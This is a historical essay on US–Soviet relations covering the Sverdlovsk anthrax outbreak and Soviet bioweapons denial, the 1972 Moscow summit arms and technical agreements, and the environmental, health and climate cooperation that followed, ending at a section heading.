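In April and May 1979 at least 68 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city closed to foreigners. A Russian émigré newspaper in West Germany published the first rumors that October. American intelligence analysts reviewed satellite images and message intercepts from the spring, found signs of an emergency around a military compound, and concluded that anthrax had escaped from it. From March 1980 the Soviet government insisted that the victims had eaten contaminated meat. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) collects the American documents.

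The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to review its evidence. He was doubtful, with some reason. Much of the information was second-hand, an American professor living in Sverdlovsk had noticed nothing unusual, and the US government was making a separate accusation about toxin weapons in Southeast Asia that investigators eventually found unsubstantiated.

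Meselson tried to settle the question through scientific contact. Meselson (1986), *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak*, describes how he asked the head of the Pugwash Conferences, which bring scientists together to discuss disarmament, to renew a request for him to visit the Soviet Union. In April 1988 he arranged for Soviet scientists to present their case and some of the autopsy data at meetings in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge. He called the contaminated-meat explanation "completely plausible" and told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported it.

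He was wrong, as his own later fieldwork showed. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Moscow let him bring a team to Sverdlovsk in June 1992 and again in August 1993. The team examined autopsy material, interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been. Their paper, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running downwind from the military compound. Independent scientists could have used much the same methods in 1980 if the Soviet government had let them in, but in 1988 they were assessing evidence that the accused government had selected.

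### Defection, denial and the admission of 1992

Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, revealed the secret when he defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the whole organization. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, published internal Soviet papers on Moscow's response. In December officials decided to keep to the contaminated-meat story. On 5 January 1990 the foreign ministry proposed telling Western governments that Sverdlovsk was under investigation and exchanging some information with the United States. The defense minister objected five days later that an exchange would contradict earlier claims that the country had never had biological weapons. The foreign ministry withdrew the wording the next day.

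The British and American ambassadors delivered a formal protest on 14 May 1990. According to Leitenberg, Western leaders and officials pressed the Soviet leadership to close the program as many as fifteen times up to July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev, who had pushed through large cuts in other weapons against his own military's wishes, repeatedly denied that the program existed, although party documents show that he knew about it.

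British and American experts first visited the facilities in January 1991 and left more suspicious than they arrived. The American Prospect reports that the first of at least three intelligence reports revealing smallpox stocks at several places in Russia came that same month, although the official Soviet stock was supposed to be at the Moscow institute that had tested samples for the WHO. Expert visits could therefore uncover a good deal once the visitors knew where to go and had a government's backing.

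Boris Yeltsin, the president of the new Russian state, finally admitted the violation. He had been the party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and believed that the KGB and the military had lied to him. In February 1992 he told President George H. W. Bush in private, and recalled saying, "We are still deceiving you, Mr. Bush." He ordered Russia in April to comply with the convention and admitted the violation publicly in an interview on 27 May. In September Russia, Britain and the United States signed a statement giving the British and Americans access to Russian military laboratories.

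### Cover, reassurance or irrelevance

Health work helped to hide the program. Biopreparat could pass as a civilian enterprise because the country needed vaccines and drugs, and the health ministry had major weapons facilities of its own. A deputy minister from the same ministry sat on the commission that certified smallpox eradication in 1979, as Slair notes. But the program's cover came from the Soviet medical industry, which would have existed without international cooperation.

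It is harder to show that cooperation made the United States less suspicious. American negotiators accepted a treaty without inspections because they thought they could not get a better one, and intelligence analysts were accusing the Soviet Union of violating it by 1980, the year the WHO declared smallpox eradicated. Some scientists were more trusting, but Wampler and Blanton give reasons unrelated to smallpox for Meselson's doubts about the accusations.

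Eradication made the Soviet violation more dangerous. After countries stopped vaccinating, the number of people without immunity grew each year, so a smallpox weapon would have done more harm. The health campaign's success therefore depended on the arms treaty, but the campaign did not visibly protect the treaty.

The other reading is that cooperation was irrelevant because different parts of the state ran each activity. This fits how decisions were made better than how the institutions were organized. Zilinskas reports that the program was even more secret than the nuclear one, because it was about to become illegal, and that very few officials had clearance. The investigators at Aralsk evidently did not. This agrees with Manela's picture of disease control continuing regardless of what happened elsewhere. Yet Zhdanov and the health ministry took part in both the smallpox campaign and the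 weapons program, so the separation lay in who knew about the weapons and who made the decisions. Neither Zilinskas nor Leitenberg describes anyone in the leadership considering the smallpox campaign when deciding about weapons.

Western funding did more than negotiation to open the former Soviet program after 1992. Russian negotiators stalled the talks on access to the military laboratories until the talks ended in 1996, and three of those laboratories were still closed when Leitenberg testified in 2014. The Biopreparat and agriculture ministry institutes opened up because American and European programs were paying to convert them to civilian work. Their scientists needed the money, and the donors could see the work they were funding.

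## How the Moscow summit package was assembled and what it contained, 1969–1972

When the biological weapons ban opened for signature in April 1972, American and Soviet officials were already preparing a much larger set of agreements for Nixon's visit to Moscow. They worked in two largely separate negotiations. The arms talks had begun in November 1969 and involved the leaders directly. The agencies that would carry out the agreements on pollution, health, space and science wrote most of those texts, and finished them in the months before the summit to meet that deadline.

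### The arms talks and the private channel

The official delegations met alternately in Helsinki and Vienna, with Gerard Smith leading the American side. From January 1971 Kissinger also discussed strategic arms privately with Dobrynin, often without telling Smith or the State Department. The Reagan Library's *Study on US Soviet Summits, 1972-79* (1985), a formerly secret history by State Department historians, reconstructs both sets of talks from the department's files, memoirs and interviews. The historians did not have the White House records, so the study is weakest on what Nixon and Kissinger decided between themselves.

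At first the two sides disagreed about which weapons to discuss. Soviet negotiators wanted to count anything that could hit Soviet territory, including American nuclear weapons in Europe. Pulcini explains that the United States could not accept this because of its commitments to NATO allies. The Soviets also wanted to settle missile defenses before offensive missiles. On 20 May 1971 the governments announced that they would conclude agreements on both at the same time, which the Nixon administration regarded as a considerable Soviet concession. Kissinger had not pressed to include submarine missiles, for reasons the historians could not establish, and bringing them in took most of the following year.

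By March 1972 Kissinger was offering to let the Soviet Union have more missile submarines than the United States if it retired old land-based missiles. Dobrynin was baffled and asked, "There must be some angle. What is it?" Kissinger replied that there was none. But the Soviet Union was building submarines steadily and the United States would have no new ones ready until 1978, so even an unequal ceiling could hold back only the Soviet program. Dobrynin had already suspected that the Americans had timed their next submarine program to begin just after the freeze expired.

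Kissinger flew to Moscow secretly in April. Nixon sent him several messages telling him not to discuss other subjects if the talks on Vietnam went badly. The Vietnam talks went badly, but Kissinger discussed missiles anyway. Brezhnev accepted a five-year freeze, after earlier offering three years, and proposed that the Soviet Union be allowed 950 submarine launchers. Nixon was angry with Kissinger but accepted the results.

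### How the technical texts reached the summit

The idea of having a group of smaller agreements ready to sign came at least partly from Moscow. Brezhnev proposed it in a letter to Nixon in January 1972. In March Nixon told Dobrynin that Kissinger was in charge of the whole summit and would assign the lesser subjects to the departments.

According to the CIA's *Record of Negotiations* (1972), Gordon MacDonald of the White House Council on Environmental Quality and K. V. Ananichev of the Soviet State Committee for Science and Technology agreed on a draft of the environmental agreement in three days of talks in Moscow, from 4 to 6 May. The draft named eleven areas of work, including air pollution, earthquake prediction and the influence of environmental changes on climate. The version that Nixon signed 17 days later, which EPA reproduces, has the same eleven areas and almost the same wording,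 so the leaders seem to have accepted the experts' text.

The health agreement built on letters exchanged in February by the American health secretary, Elliot Richardson, and his Soviet counterpart, Petrovsky. They had set up a joint committee and chosen cancer, heart disease and environmental health as its first subjects. President Dwight Eisenhower had proposed joint work on cancer and heart disease in January 1958, as McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser who was now president of the Ford Foundation, reminded Congress in hearings published as the House Committee on Science and Astronautics' *U.S.-U.S.S.R. Cooperative Agreements* (1972).

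*Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, written shortly before the trip, listed seven agreements that should be ready to announce in Moscow, covering space, the environment, health, science and technology, merchant shipping, incidents at sea, and a joint commercial commission. Kissinger advised Nixon that, apart from the commercial matters, "you will probably not want to take much time" on them with the Soviet leaders. He expected Nixon to sign only the space agreement, but Nixon also signed the environmental one. The shipping agreement was not ready to sign.

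Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that the prospect of the summit served to "prod our two bureaucracies" into finishing their work. He also recalled that the hardest problem was deciding who would get the credit. The departments wanted recognition for their negotiating and Nixon wanted a share of the glory, so they agreed to postpone most of the signings until the summit. On 23 May, at their first full session, Nixon and Brezhnev arranged to sign an agreement each day to get the most publicity. With a signing planned for each day, the pollution and health agreements probably came before the missile agreements because their texts were ready first.

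Tying everything to one meeting also meant that a dispute over Vietnam could hold up unrelated agreements on cancer and earthquakes. On 8 May, in response to North Vietnam's offensive, Nixon announced that the United States would resume bombing around Hanoi and mine Haiphong harbor, where Soviet ships were unloading. Kissinger expected the Soviet leaders to cancel the summit and suggested that the Americans cancel first, until Treasury Secretary John Connally persuaded him and Nixon that they would be blamed if they did. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who helped prepare the summit and later defected, wrote that the Soviet leadership was by then too committed to seriously consider cancelling.

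### What Nixon and Kissinger thought the agreements were for

In *Richard Nixon's address to joint session of Congress (June 1, 1972)*, Nixon (1972) promised a "vested interest", but he made a more modest claim in his memoirs. In the passage that the Nixon Foundation quotes, he wrote that nobody thought technical and commercial ties could prevent wars "by themselves", but that Soviet leaders would have to count those ties among the possible losses when they considered some adventure abroad. Kissinger claimed even less in his memoirs, describing the accords as "not politically significant". He thought they showed that two major industrial powers had interests in common.

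Kissinger's advice to Nixon in May 1972 reflects the same low opinion of the agreements that he expressed later. Nixon, however, was trying to win over an audience. He needed Congress to pay for a joint space flight planned for 1975. The diary of his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, records worries that the draft speech had no "cheer lines".

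Kissinger was describing what the agreements meant when they were signed, while Nixon was predicting what they would do later, so the two men did not quite contradict each other. Modest projects might have grown into something that both governments were reluctant to lose. The smallpox campaign had gone well with little attention from the leaders, so political insignificance was not necessarily bad for the work. But it was a problem for Nixon's theory, because the prospect of losing a project that the Soviet leadership hardly noticed would not restrain them much.

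Bundy gave Congress a better argument for Nixon's position than Nixon did. He conceded that scientists might achieve more if governments left them in their own laboratories, but thought that any serious communication between two such different societies had value beyond its own field. His evidence was mostly about learning within a field. Arms negotiators had spent 14 years learning about the subject and each other, and the officials who arranged visits by orchestras and dancers had become much better at it. His nearest example of an effect across fields was that each country's scholars now understood the other country better, which gave negotiators more reliable analysis. His evidence makes it plausible that contact in general helped, but it does not show that medical cooperation, for example, made a missile agreement easier.

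### What Moscow wanted

Soviet leaders cared a great deal about status. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that when Brezhnev met Kissinger in April, he wanted to negotiate "in a big way" and saw "petty things" as useful only as a corollary of big ones. Kissinger assured him that the United States was treating the Soviet Union as a complete equal.

The most important document for this purpose was the Basic Principles of Relations, a twelve-point declaration that Nixon and Brezhnev signed on 29 May. State Department historians found that Soviet leaders read it as American recognition of their full equality as a superpower. *Superpower Diplomacy*, an American Foreign Relations reference article, is harsher. It describes the declaration as a Soviet draft that the United States accepted without significant changes and that obscured the conflicts between the two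 countries. Nixon had not told his secretary of state, William Rogers, about the declaration. He admitted this to Brezhnev at their first meeting in Moscow, and Brezhnev sympathetically arranged for the draft to appear in a way that would avoid embarrassment.

The Basic Principles declaration was the closest thing to a formal statement of the package. In it, the two governments promised to avoid military confrontations, continue limiting arms, expand trade and cooperate in science. In the tenth principle, as printed in ["The World and Japan" Database's text of 1972], they promised to create joint commissions where feasible to give their cooperation "a permanent character". The declaration did not make any of these promises conditional on another.

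Moscow also wanted trade. Dobrynin had told Kissinger in January that the Kremlin was "eager" to sign a trade agreement as well as an arms agreement at the summit. In Moscow the Soviet trade minister proposed buying $750 million of American grain over three years, with a credit line of $500 million. Soviet leaders wanted the lower tariffs that the United States gave most of its trading partners. The Americans insisted that the Soviet Union first repay its debts from the Second World War, and the two sides could not agree on the terms. Kissinger saw most economic deals as favors to the Soviet Union and deliberately left them until last. The summit therefore produced only a plan for a commercial commission. The substantial deals followed in what the Senate Finance Committee's *Background Materials Relating to the United States-Soviet Union Commercial Agreements* (1974) calls a "series of interrelated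 agreements".

There is less evidence about technology. Shevchenko wrote that some Soviet military leaders hoped arms limits would save money and give the country a "breathing space" to narrow the technological gap. Helmut Sonnenfeldt, who attended the summit as a member of Kissinger's staff, pointed out that Soviet arms spending never leveled off. He agreed with Shevchenko that Nixon's opening to China hurried Moscow into negotiating. At his last private meeting with Nixon, Brezhnev hinted that the two countries might jointly monitor China's nuclear ambitions, but Nixon did not encourage him.

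### Whether anyone traded a technical agreement for an arms concession

The State Department historians describe the final arms bargaining in detail without mentioning any technical agreement. The negotiators traded one point about missiles for another. For example, Kissinger persuaded the Soviet side to count the missiles on one class of old nuclear submarines, and in return agreed not to count those on an even older class of diesel submarines unless they were modern missiles.

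The timing is also evidence against a trade. Bundy dated the signing of all four technical agreements to 23 and 24 May, and Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, were still arguing about missiles in the early hours of 26 May. If the Americans had wanted to use the technical agreements as leverage, they would hardly have signed them first. Also, the people who drafted the environmental text had no authority over missiles.

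Linkage actually operated in trade. On 23 May Nixon told Brezhnev that his own reputation as a cold warrior would help him win support in Congress for improved commerce, "assuming there is progress in other areas". Soviet leaders may still have conceded something on missiles because they valued the summit as a whole, and White House records might contain evidence of a bargain that the historians missed. But the historians' evidence indicates that neither side made concessions on arms in exchange for the technical agreements.

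The deadline affected the arms texts more visibly. On 23 May Brezhnev seemed to offer a complete freeze on the size of missiles and silos. Nixon and Kissinger instead suggested letting both grow by up to 15 percent, until Smith's military adviser in Helsinki noticed that this would halt an American program to put several warheads on each Minuteman missile. Gromyko then withdrew Brezhnev's offer after a Politburo meeting. On 26 May the Soviet side accepted the American position on silos and insisted on signing that evening. The delegations finished the drafts on the way to Moscow, and Nixon and Brezhnev had to sign corrected copies privately the next day. Kissinger concluded that "heads of government should not negotiate complex subjects".

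### The ABM Treaty

The treaty limited missile defenses to make nuclear war less likely. The reasoning was that if one country could shoot down most incoming missiles, the other would build more to be sure that some got through. The treaty therefore banned any defense of a whole country and allowed each side just two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972, University of Minnesota Human Rights Library) limits each site to 100 launchers and 100 interceptor missiles within a radius of 150 kilometers. The two sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometers apart so that together they could not protect a large region.

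Other clauses closed off ways around these limits. Neither country could develop, test or deploy defenses based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers. The two countries also could not give anti-aircraft missiles the ability to stop long-range missiles. New early-warning radars had to be at the edge of the country and face outward, because a radar in the interior could guide interceptors.

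The treaty required the United States to abandon a site it had begun in Montana but let it keep the one under construction in North Dakota. The Soviet Union kept its existing defenses around Moscow. In a protocol of July 1974, the two governments halved each country's allowance to one site and 100 interceptors. This was an easy step, since the State Department had reported in June 1972 that neither country had started building the kind of site it later gave up.

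The ABM Treaty had no end date, but either government could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its "supreme interests". On 9 May 1972 the American delegation formally warned that failure to agree on fuller limits for offensive weapons within five years could be grounds for withdrawal. The American government thus linked staying in the treaty to progress on offensive arms, but not to the technical agreements.

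### The Interim Agreement

The Interim Agreement stopped both countries from starting new silos for intercontinental missiles. It also set ceilings for submarine launchers, which a country could reach only by retiring an equal number of older launchers. The table gives the State Department's figures.

| Limit | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | About 1,618 |
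| Submarine launchers allowed without retiring older ones | 656 | 740 |
| Maximum submarine launchers | 710 | 950 |
| Maximum modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

The Soviet figure for land-based launchers was an American estimate, and the Arms Control Association's anniversary account gives 1,607. The United States would have had to retire 54 older land-based missiles to reach 710 submarine launchers (Aerospace Corporation, 2021). Nixon and Kissinger agreed not to do so during the agreement's five-year term.

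The first two rows add up to 1,710 American launchers and about 2,358 Soviet ones, a Soviet lead of 38 percent. These totals are misleading on their own because the agreement did not limit bombers or the number of warheads on each missile, as the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* notes. Both countries could therefore add a great deal of destructive power without violating the agreement. Smith and Rogers knew that the United States led in several areas outside the freeze, and worried mainly that unequal numbers would look bad.

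The limit on silo size also had a loophole. The two sides agreed not to enlarge a silo's dimensions by more than 10 to 15 percent, but Kissinger did not realize at the time that a 15 percent increase could add 32 percent to its volume. Soviet engineers were already planning a larger missile that would fit.

### Checking compliance

Neither arms agreement allowed inspectors on the ground. Each country monitored the other with "national technical means", chiefly satellites. Both promised not to interfere with these systems or hide weapons from them.

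Satellite pictures could be ambiguous, so the governments created the Standing Consultative Commission. If American analysts saw an unexplained silo, for example, their government could raise it there, and the Soviet side could choose to supply information to explain it. The commission also had to work out procedures for dismantling old launchers, and could discuss amendments and interference with satellites. It had no power to rule that either side had broken an agreement, but it gave the two governments a regular place to argue about compliance in private.

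### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships bumped into each other, and aircraft from both sides made threatening passes. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Naval officials handled almost all of the negotiation. They met in Moscow in October 1971 and opened a second round in Washington on 4 May 1972. Nixon decided to mine Haiphong four days later, but the negotiators still finished the agreement.

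The main dispute was over how close ships and aircraft could come to one another. The Soviet side wanted exact figures, while the Americans preferred a general duty of caution. The final text largely followed the American approach. John Warner, the secretary of the navy, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed it on 25 May, the date given in the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022).

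The rules are practical:

- Ships must take steps to avoid collisions, stay out of the other side's formations, and avoid maneuvers where sea traffic is heavy.
- Ships watching the other navy must keep a safe distance.
- Crews must not simulate attacks on the other side's ships, launch objects toward them or shine lights on their bridges.
- Pilots must approach with great caution and must not perform aerobatics over ships or drop dangerous objects near them.
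- Ships must use recognized signals when maneuvering close together, and warn others when submarines are exercising nearby.
- Each side should normally give three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft.

The navies exchanged information about incidents through their attachés in Washington and Moscow and met every year to review the agreement. In May 1973 they added a protocol against simulated attacks on nonmilitary ships. The agreement did not limit the size or weapons of either fleet, so the navies could follow it without settling which of them should be stronger.

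### The legal form of the package

The agreements varied in how long they lasted and who oversaw them. The table draws on the agreement texts, Kissinger's memorandum and *Soviet-U.S. Bilateral Agreements* (Horelick, 1978), a list by the CIA's national intelligence officer for the Soviet Union.

| Agreement | Duration | Who looked after it |
|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Unlimited, with a review every five years | Standing Consultative Commission |
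| Interim Agreement | Five years | Standing Consultative Commission |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | Three years, renewing automatically | The two navies, meeting annually |
| Environment | Five years, renewing automatically | Joint committee, normally meeting annually |
| Health | Five years, renewable | Joint committee |
| Space | Five years, with a new agreement in 1977 | NASA and the Soviet Academy of Sciences |
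| Science and technology | Five years, with a new agreement in 1977 | Joint commission |

The arms agreements restricted what each government could build. The technical agreements mostly set out how to decide what to do, and Bundy described them as statements of "purposes and procedures" without concrete plans. The planned space flight was the exception. The environmental agreement names no sum of money and creates no common fund, which left each side to pay for its own work.

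The technical agreements were more promising than the exchanges of the previous 14 years for two reasons. Bundy noted that working agencies would now deal directly with each other, whereas diplomats had negotiated most of the earlier programs. GAO's *A Progress Report on United States-Soviet Union Cooperative Programs* observed that the earlier agreements had mainly sent specialists on visits, while the new ones were meant to solve problems jointly. Under the environmental agreement, arrangements between individual institutes would also stay valid even if the governments ended the main agreement.

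The environmental agreement had no clause making it depend on the arms limits or on Soviet conduct elsewhere. The agreements in the package were therefore linked politically but not legally, and either government could drop one without breaching the others.

### Seven more agreements in 1973 and 1974

Nixon and Brezhnev met again in Washington in June 1973 and in Moscow in the summer of 1974. Horelick lists seven more technical agreements from these two summits, bringing the total to eleven.

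| Date | New technical agreements |
|---|---|
| June 1973 | Agriculture; transportation; studies of the world ocean; peaceful uses of atomic energy |
| June 1974 | Energy; artificial heart research; housing and other construction |

The atomic energy agreement ran for ten years and concentrated on fusion, fast-breeder reactors and basic physics. At least one of the other agreements was easier to end than the environmental agreement, because it lasted five years and could be extended only if both governments agreed (United Nations Treaty Series, 1974). Either government could therefore let it expire by doing nothing.

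The second group of agreements came as the arms talks were slowing down. Nixon went to Moscow in 1974 without a new agreement on long-range missiles, although he and Brezhnev signed a limit on underground nuclear tests and the protocol on missile defenses. The technical agreements gave the leaders something else to sign, which may have been part of their appeal. Presidents Gerald Ford and Jimmy Carter emphasized such subjects less at their summits with Brezhnev and signed no agreements on them there.

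## Environmental, health and science cooperation in practice, from 1972

The technical agreements of May 1972 named hardly any specific projects, so agencies and scientists had to find them themselves. The environmental agreement is the best example of how they did this. Amramina (2021), in *A Common Language of the Earth*, reconstructs the agreement's history from American and Russian archives and interviews with 34 participants, most of them working scientists rather than officials.

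### How a project started

A joint committee ran the agreement. Its first chairmen were Russell Train, who headed the White House Council on Environmental Quality and later the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and Evgeny Fedorov, the head of the Soviet weather service. At its first meeting, in Moscow in September 1972, the committee approved 30 topics within the agreement's 11 areas and assigned each area to one or more working groups. Each group had an American and a Soviet chairman, who compared what their countries were already doing and proposed projects. Institutes on each side carried out the projects.

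Working relationships could take years to develop. The main partners in one water pollution project were an EPA laboratory in Duluth, Minnesota, and a biology institute at Borok, north of Moscow. They began exchanging visits in 1973. The Americans got tours of fish farms, which they "could have done without", but little data. In 1974 the Soviet scientists did not attend a workshop in Duluth. The two institutes nevertheless held symposia in 1975, 1976 and 1979 and published the papers. By the late 1970s American scientists were inviting Soviet colleagues to give talks without asking the EPA to arrange it, and an American and a Soviet researcher published joint papers in 1984 and 1989.

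The eleven areas fared very differently, as Amramina's account shows.

| Area | What came of it |
|---|---|
| Air pollution | A joint experiment on airborne particles in Soviet Georgia in 1979; the group stopped work by the mid-1980s |
| Water pollution | Three symposia, joint papers, and a comparison of pollution control on American and Soviet rivers |
| Pollution from farming | A symposium on pesticides in Tbilisi in 1976 |
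| Cities | Exchange visits and a report on traffic in 1981 |
| Nature and preserves | Plant-collecting expeditions, and research cruises to study seals and walruses |
| Marine pollution | Twenty planned topics; other groups took over the research and the rest collapsed |
| Biological and genetic effects of pollution | Exchanges of data on chemicals that cause mutations |
| Climate | Field experiments, shared climate records, several books and a satellite instrument |
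| Earthquake prediction | Long-running joint fieldwork |
| Arctic ecosystems | The joint committee moved the projects to other groups in late 1973 |
| Environmental law | Regular meetings into the mid-1980s, and a Soviet edition of an American book on pollution, with 30,000 copies |

Field sciences did best, probably because each side had something the other could not get at home. Francis Fay, an American biologist, wrote that he and his Soviet colleagues had started their careers knowing only the walruses on their own side of the Bering Sea. He learned Russian to read Soviet papers and joined Soviet research cruises. Train told Congress in 1975 that joint work on a Soviet Arctic island had produced information on snow geese that American officials had already used to change hunting limits on the Pacific coast.

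City planners had much less to exchange. The Americans offered Atlanta and San Francisco for a joint study, and the Soviet side offered Leningrad but never named a second city. The two sides produced only one report, on urban traffic, which recommended higher parking fees although Soviet cities did not charge for parking.

### What the agreement made possible

Scientists had tried to set up joint projects before the summit, and their failures give some idea of what the agreement added. In 1970 the Soviet geophysicist Valeriya Troitskaya proposed measuring electromagnetic activity near the poles with the University of Alaska. Each side would have got measurements from places it could not reach, and the Soviet side would also have got better equipment. Both countries' academies of sciences endorsed the plan, but it apparently failed because the Soviet academy's foreign department, which Amramina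 describes as a KGB field office, did not approve it. The Americans could also be obstructive. A plan for joint research in high-energy physics failed in the same period while the US Atomic Energy Commission and the National Academy of Sciences argued over who had the right to approve it.

The environmental agreement gave such projects official status and relaxed some security rules. By the end of 1972, the US government was letting Soviet visitors under the agreement into areas previously closed to them, including Alaska. The Soviet government had still been rejecting any project in the polar regions in 1972, but it accepted Arctic research as part of the program.

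Historians disagree about how isolated Soviet scientists had been. Doose (2021), in *A global problem in a divided world*, a history of the climate work under the agreement, argues that most were well integrated into international research between 1955 and 1980. If so, the agreement added less than it seems. Amramina replies that this was true of the Soviet academy's leaders, but younger and mid-level scientists had only sporadic contact with the West, and often none outside official programs. Troitskaya's case supports Amramina, because she headed a department and was allowed to travel to capitalist countries, yet could not get a joint project approved before 1972.

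This is fairly good evidence that the political opening of 1972 helped scientists. It does not show that the missile agreements in particular helped, since the two governments could in principle have signed the environmental agreement without them.

### The General Accounting Office review

GAO's 1975 review covered the environmental, space, and science and technology agreements but not the health agreement. The auditors read minutes and trip reports, interviewed officials in 12 government departments and agencies, and questioned people at six universities and colleges. Most of their evidence dated from 1973. They found that the United States had so far gained little technically, a finding that therefore applies to roughly the first eighteen months.

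GAO's examples show how slowly cooperation moved. Under the science and technology agreement, the two sides had planned to start exchanging information on water resources in 1972, but by October 1973 they had exchanged none. The US Bureau of Reclamation wrote to its Soviet partner on 21 May 1973 to arrange an exchange and received a translated reply on 30 September. The Soviet side wanted to send 22 people in late October, but the Bureau postponed the visit because that was too late in the year.

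The auditors found several causes for the delays.

Apart from the space flight, the programs had no budgets of their own. Agencies paid for the environmental work out of their general funds and had spent only about $500,000 on it by September 1973, whereas NASA expected the joint space flight to cost $250 million. Travel was particularly hard to fund because the Soviet government was short of dollars and wanted the host country to pay for visitors, but some American agencies doubted they could legally do so.

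GAO thought that fewer, properly funded projects would achieve more. By November 1973 the environmental working groups had identified 109 topics, and two of the groups could not agree on which should study polar bears. Under the science and technology agreement, a joint commission had approved 44 projects in nine areas by the end of that year.

The working group on marine pollution received technical information from the Soviet side but could not afford outside translators, who charged about $10 a page, so its chairman could not tell whether the information was any good. The coordinator of a chemistry project wanted to send scientists to the Soviet Union but could find no qualified American who spoke Russian.

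**Secrecy and bargaining.** Soviet officials refused three American requests to visit a large dam, so the US government turned down a Soviet request to see the Grand Coulee Dam in Washington State. The Soviets then approached an American company that had supplied equipment for the dam and got a two-day tour. The National Science Foundation told GAO that it was moving slowly on computer cooperation to avoid giving the Soviet Union technology without getting anything in return.

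The agencies did not dispute that the benefits had been small so far, but the National Science Foundation objected that it was too early to demand any. Environmental officials had never expected large returns for at least five years. Of eleven American chairmen in the environmental program, six expected the exchange of technology to favor the Soviet Union in the end, and five thought both sides could benefit.

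The review is therefore better evidence of why cooperation was hard to start than of how valuable it eventually became. A few projects were already becoming more substantial. The US Department of the Interior awarded a $171,000 contract to design a component for testing in an experimental Soviet power generator near Moscow. By mid-1974, American instruments and technicians were in the Soviet Union for projects on air pollution and earthquake prediction.

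GAO suggested that Congress consider funding the agreements directly and asking for an annual progress report on each. Direct funding would probably have helped with translation and travel, but it might have made the programs easier to cut, because Congress could have ended them by removing a single item from the budget. Spreading small costs across many agencies was inefficient but made the work less conspicuous.

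### Health and the artificial heart

Neither GAO nor Amramina reports a treatment or working device from the joint work on cancer, heart disease and environmental health, or from the 1974 artificial heart agreement, but neither set out to study these efforts.

The reported results are mixed. Amramina cites Anna Geltzer's history of US–Soviet biomedical cooperation from 1956 to 1977, which includes the first five years of the health agreement. Geltzer found that participants interpreted each other's behavior in Cold War terms and came away with a distorted picture of how research worked on the other side. Soviet authorities also rejected American proposals for joint work in epidemiology, the study of how disease is distributed in a population. This seriously restricted the environmental health program, because researchers need epidemiological data to find out whether pollution is making people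 ill.

Some of the clearest results for health came from the environmental agreement instead. Its working group on biological and genetic effects brought American geneticists together with the Institute of General Genetics in Moscow, which opened two laboratories for the project. The Soviet scientists gained regular access to American research on how pollutants cause mutations. In return, the Americans received Soviet data on the toxic effects of heavy metals and on cancer risks from asbestos, vinyl chloride and the insecticide DDT. The group exchanged results but never did joint research, partly because of Soviet secrecy and partly because larger groups were working on similar subjects.

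Officials could sometimes use one agreement to get around an obstacle in another. After the Soviet side said it could not study the health effects of noise under the environmental agreement, the EPA told GAO that it was arranging to do the work under the health agreement.

### The climate working group

Both governments were originally interested in controlling the weather. EHNE's *From climate wars to climate change* describes large military weather-modification programs on both sides from the 1960s, including American cloud seeding to produce heavy rain during the Vietnam War. In the early 1970s, scientists in both countries began to realize that people were already changing the climate by accident. According to Doose, the two countries worked together on this mainly because they needed data, though politics kept interfering.

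The climate group first met in Leningrad in June 1974 and became one of the largest groups under the agreement. Over the years, participants came from 41 American universities, 18 institutes of the Soviet academy, NASA and both countries' weather agencies. They studied past climates, built mathematical climate models and measured the atmosphere.

#### Reconstructing the ice age

John Imbrie, a geologist at Brown University, was leading an American effort to map the earth as it was during the last ice age. The map had no data for the Soviet Union, about a sixth of the world's land, so Imbrie took a team to Moscow in 1976. The Soviet academy introduced them to meteorologists and hydrologists, who could not understand what the Americans wanted because the Soviet academic system treated the study of ancient climates as part of geology and had no separate name for it. The confusion cleared up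 because some of the Americans already knew Soviet specialists personally, such as the glaciologist Mikhail Grosswald.

Politics interfered with this project on both sides. Evgenia Gurtovaya, who administered it at the Institute of Geography in Moscow, told Amramina that the Soviet authorities once cancelled a visit to the United States at the last minute because the delegation had too few Communist Party members. During a visit in 1978, the head of the Soviet team, Innokenty Gerasimov, asked to stop in Illinois to see a geological deposit. The American hosts needed permission from the State Department, which they received at two in the morning. On the last day of the visit, Gerasimov declined to accept a letter from two members of Congress about the treatment of Soviet dissidents.

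The next meeting was due in the Soviet Union in July 1980, seven months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. The US government was cutting back scientific contacts and boycotting the Moscow Olympics. Imbrie asked his colleagues whether they still wanted to go, and their answers ranged from a definite yes to a definite no. Five people volunteered, including Imbrie, but he fell ill and the other four went to Siberia. On the day the Olympics opened, the American and Soviet scientists agreed on a timetable for publishing their results.

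The EPA had encouraged scientists to continue low-level work that clearly benefited the United States, and the trip was part of such a project. Gilbert Peterson, a young American researcher, spent six months in Moscow collecting Soviet publications on ancient pollen, which shows what plants grew in a region and therefore what its climate was like. His collection filled the gap in American reconstructions of the Northern Hemisphere's climate. The project also led to two books on the United States, published in 1983, and one on the Soviet Union, published in 1984. All three appeared in both English and Russian.

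The most persuasive testimony about the value of the data comes from Alan Hecht, who led the American group in Siberia. He complained in the official trip report about the dirt, the disorganization and the standard of Soviet field geology, but he still concluded that the Soviet pollen and glacial data were "vital to a global understanding of climatic change" and that the Americans should push ahead.

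#### Balloons and satellites

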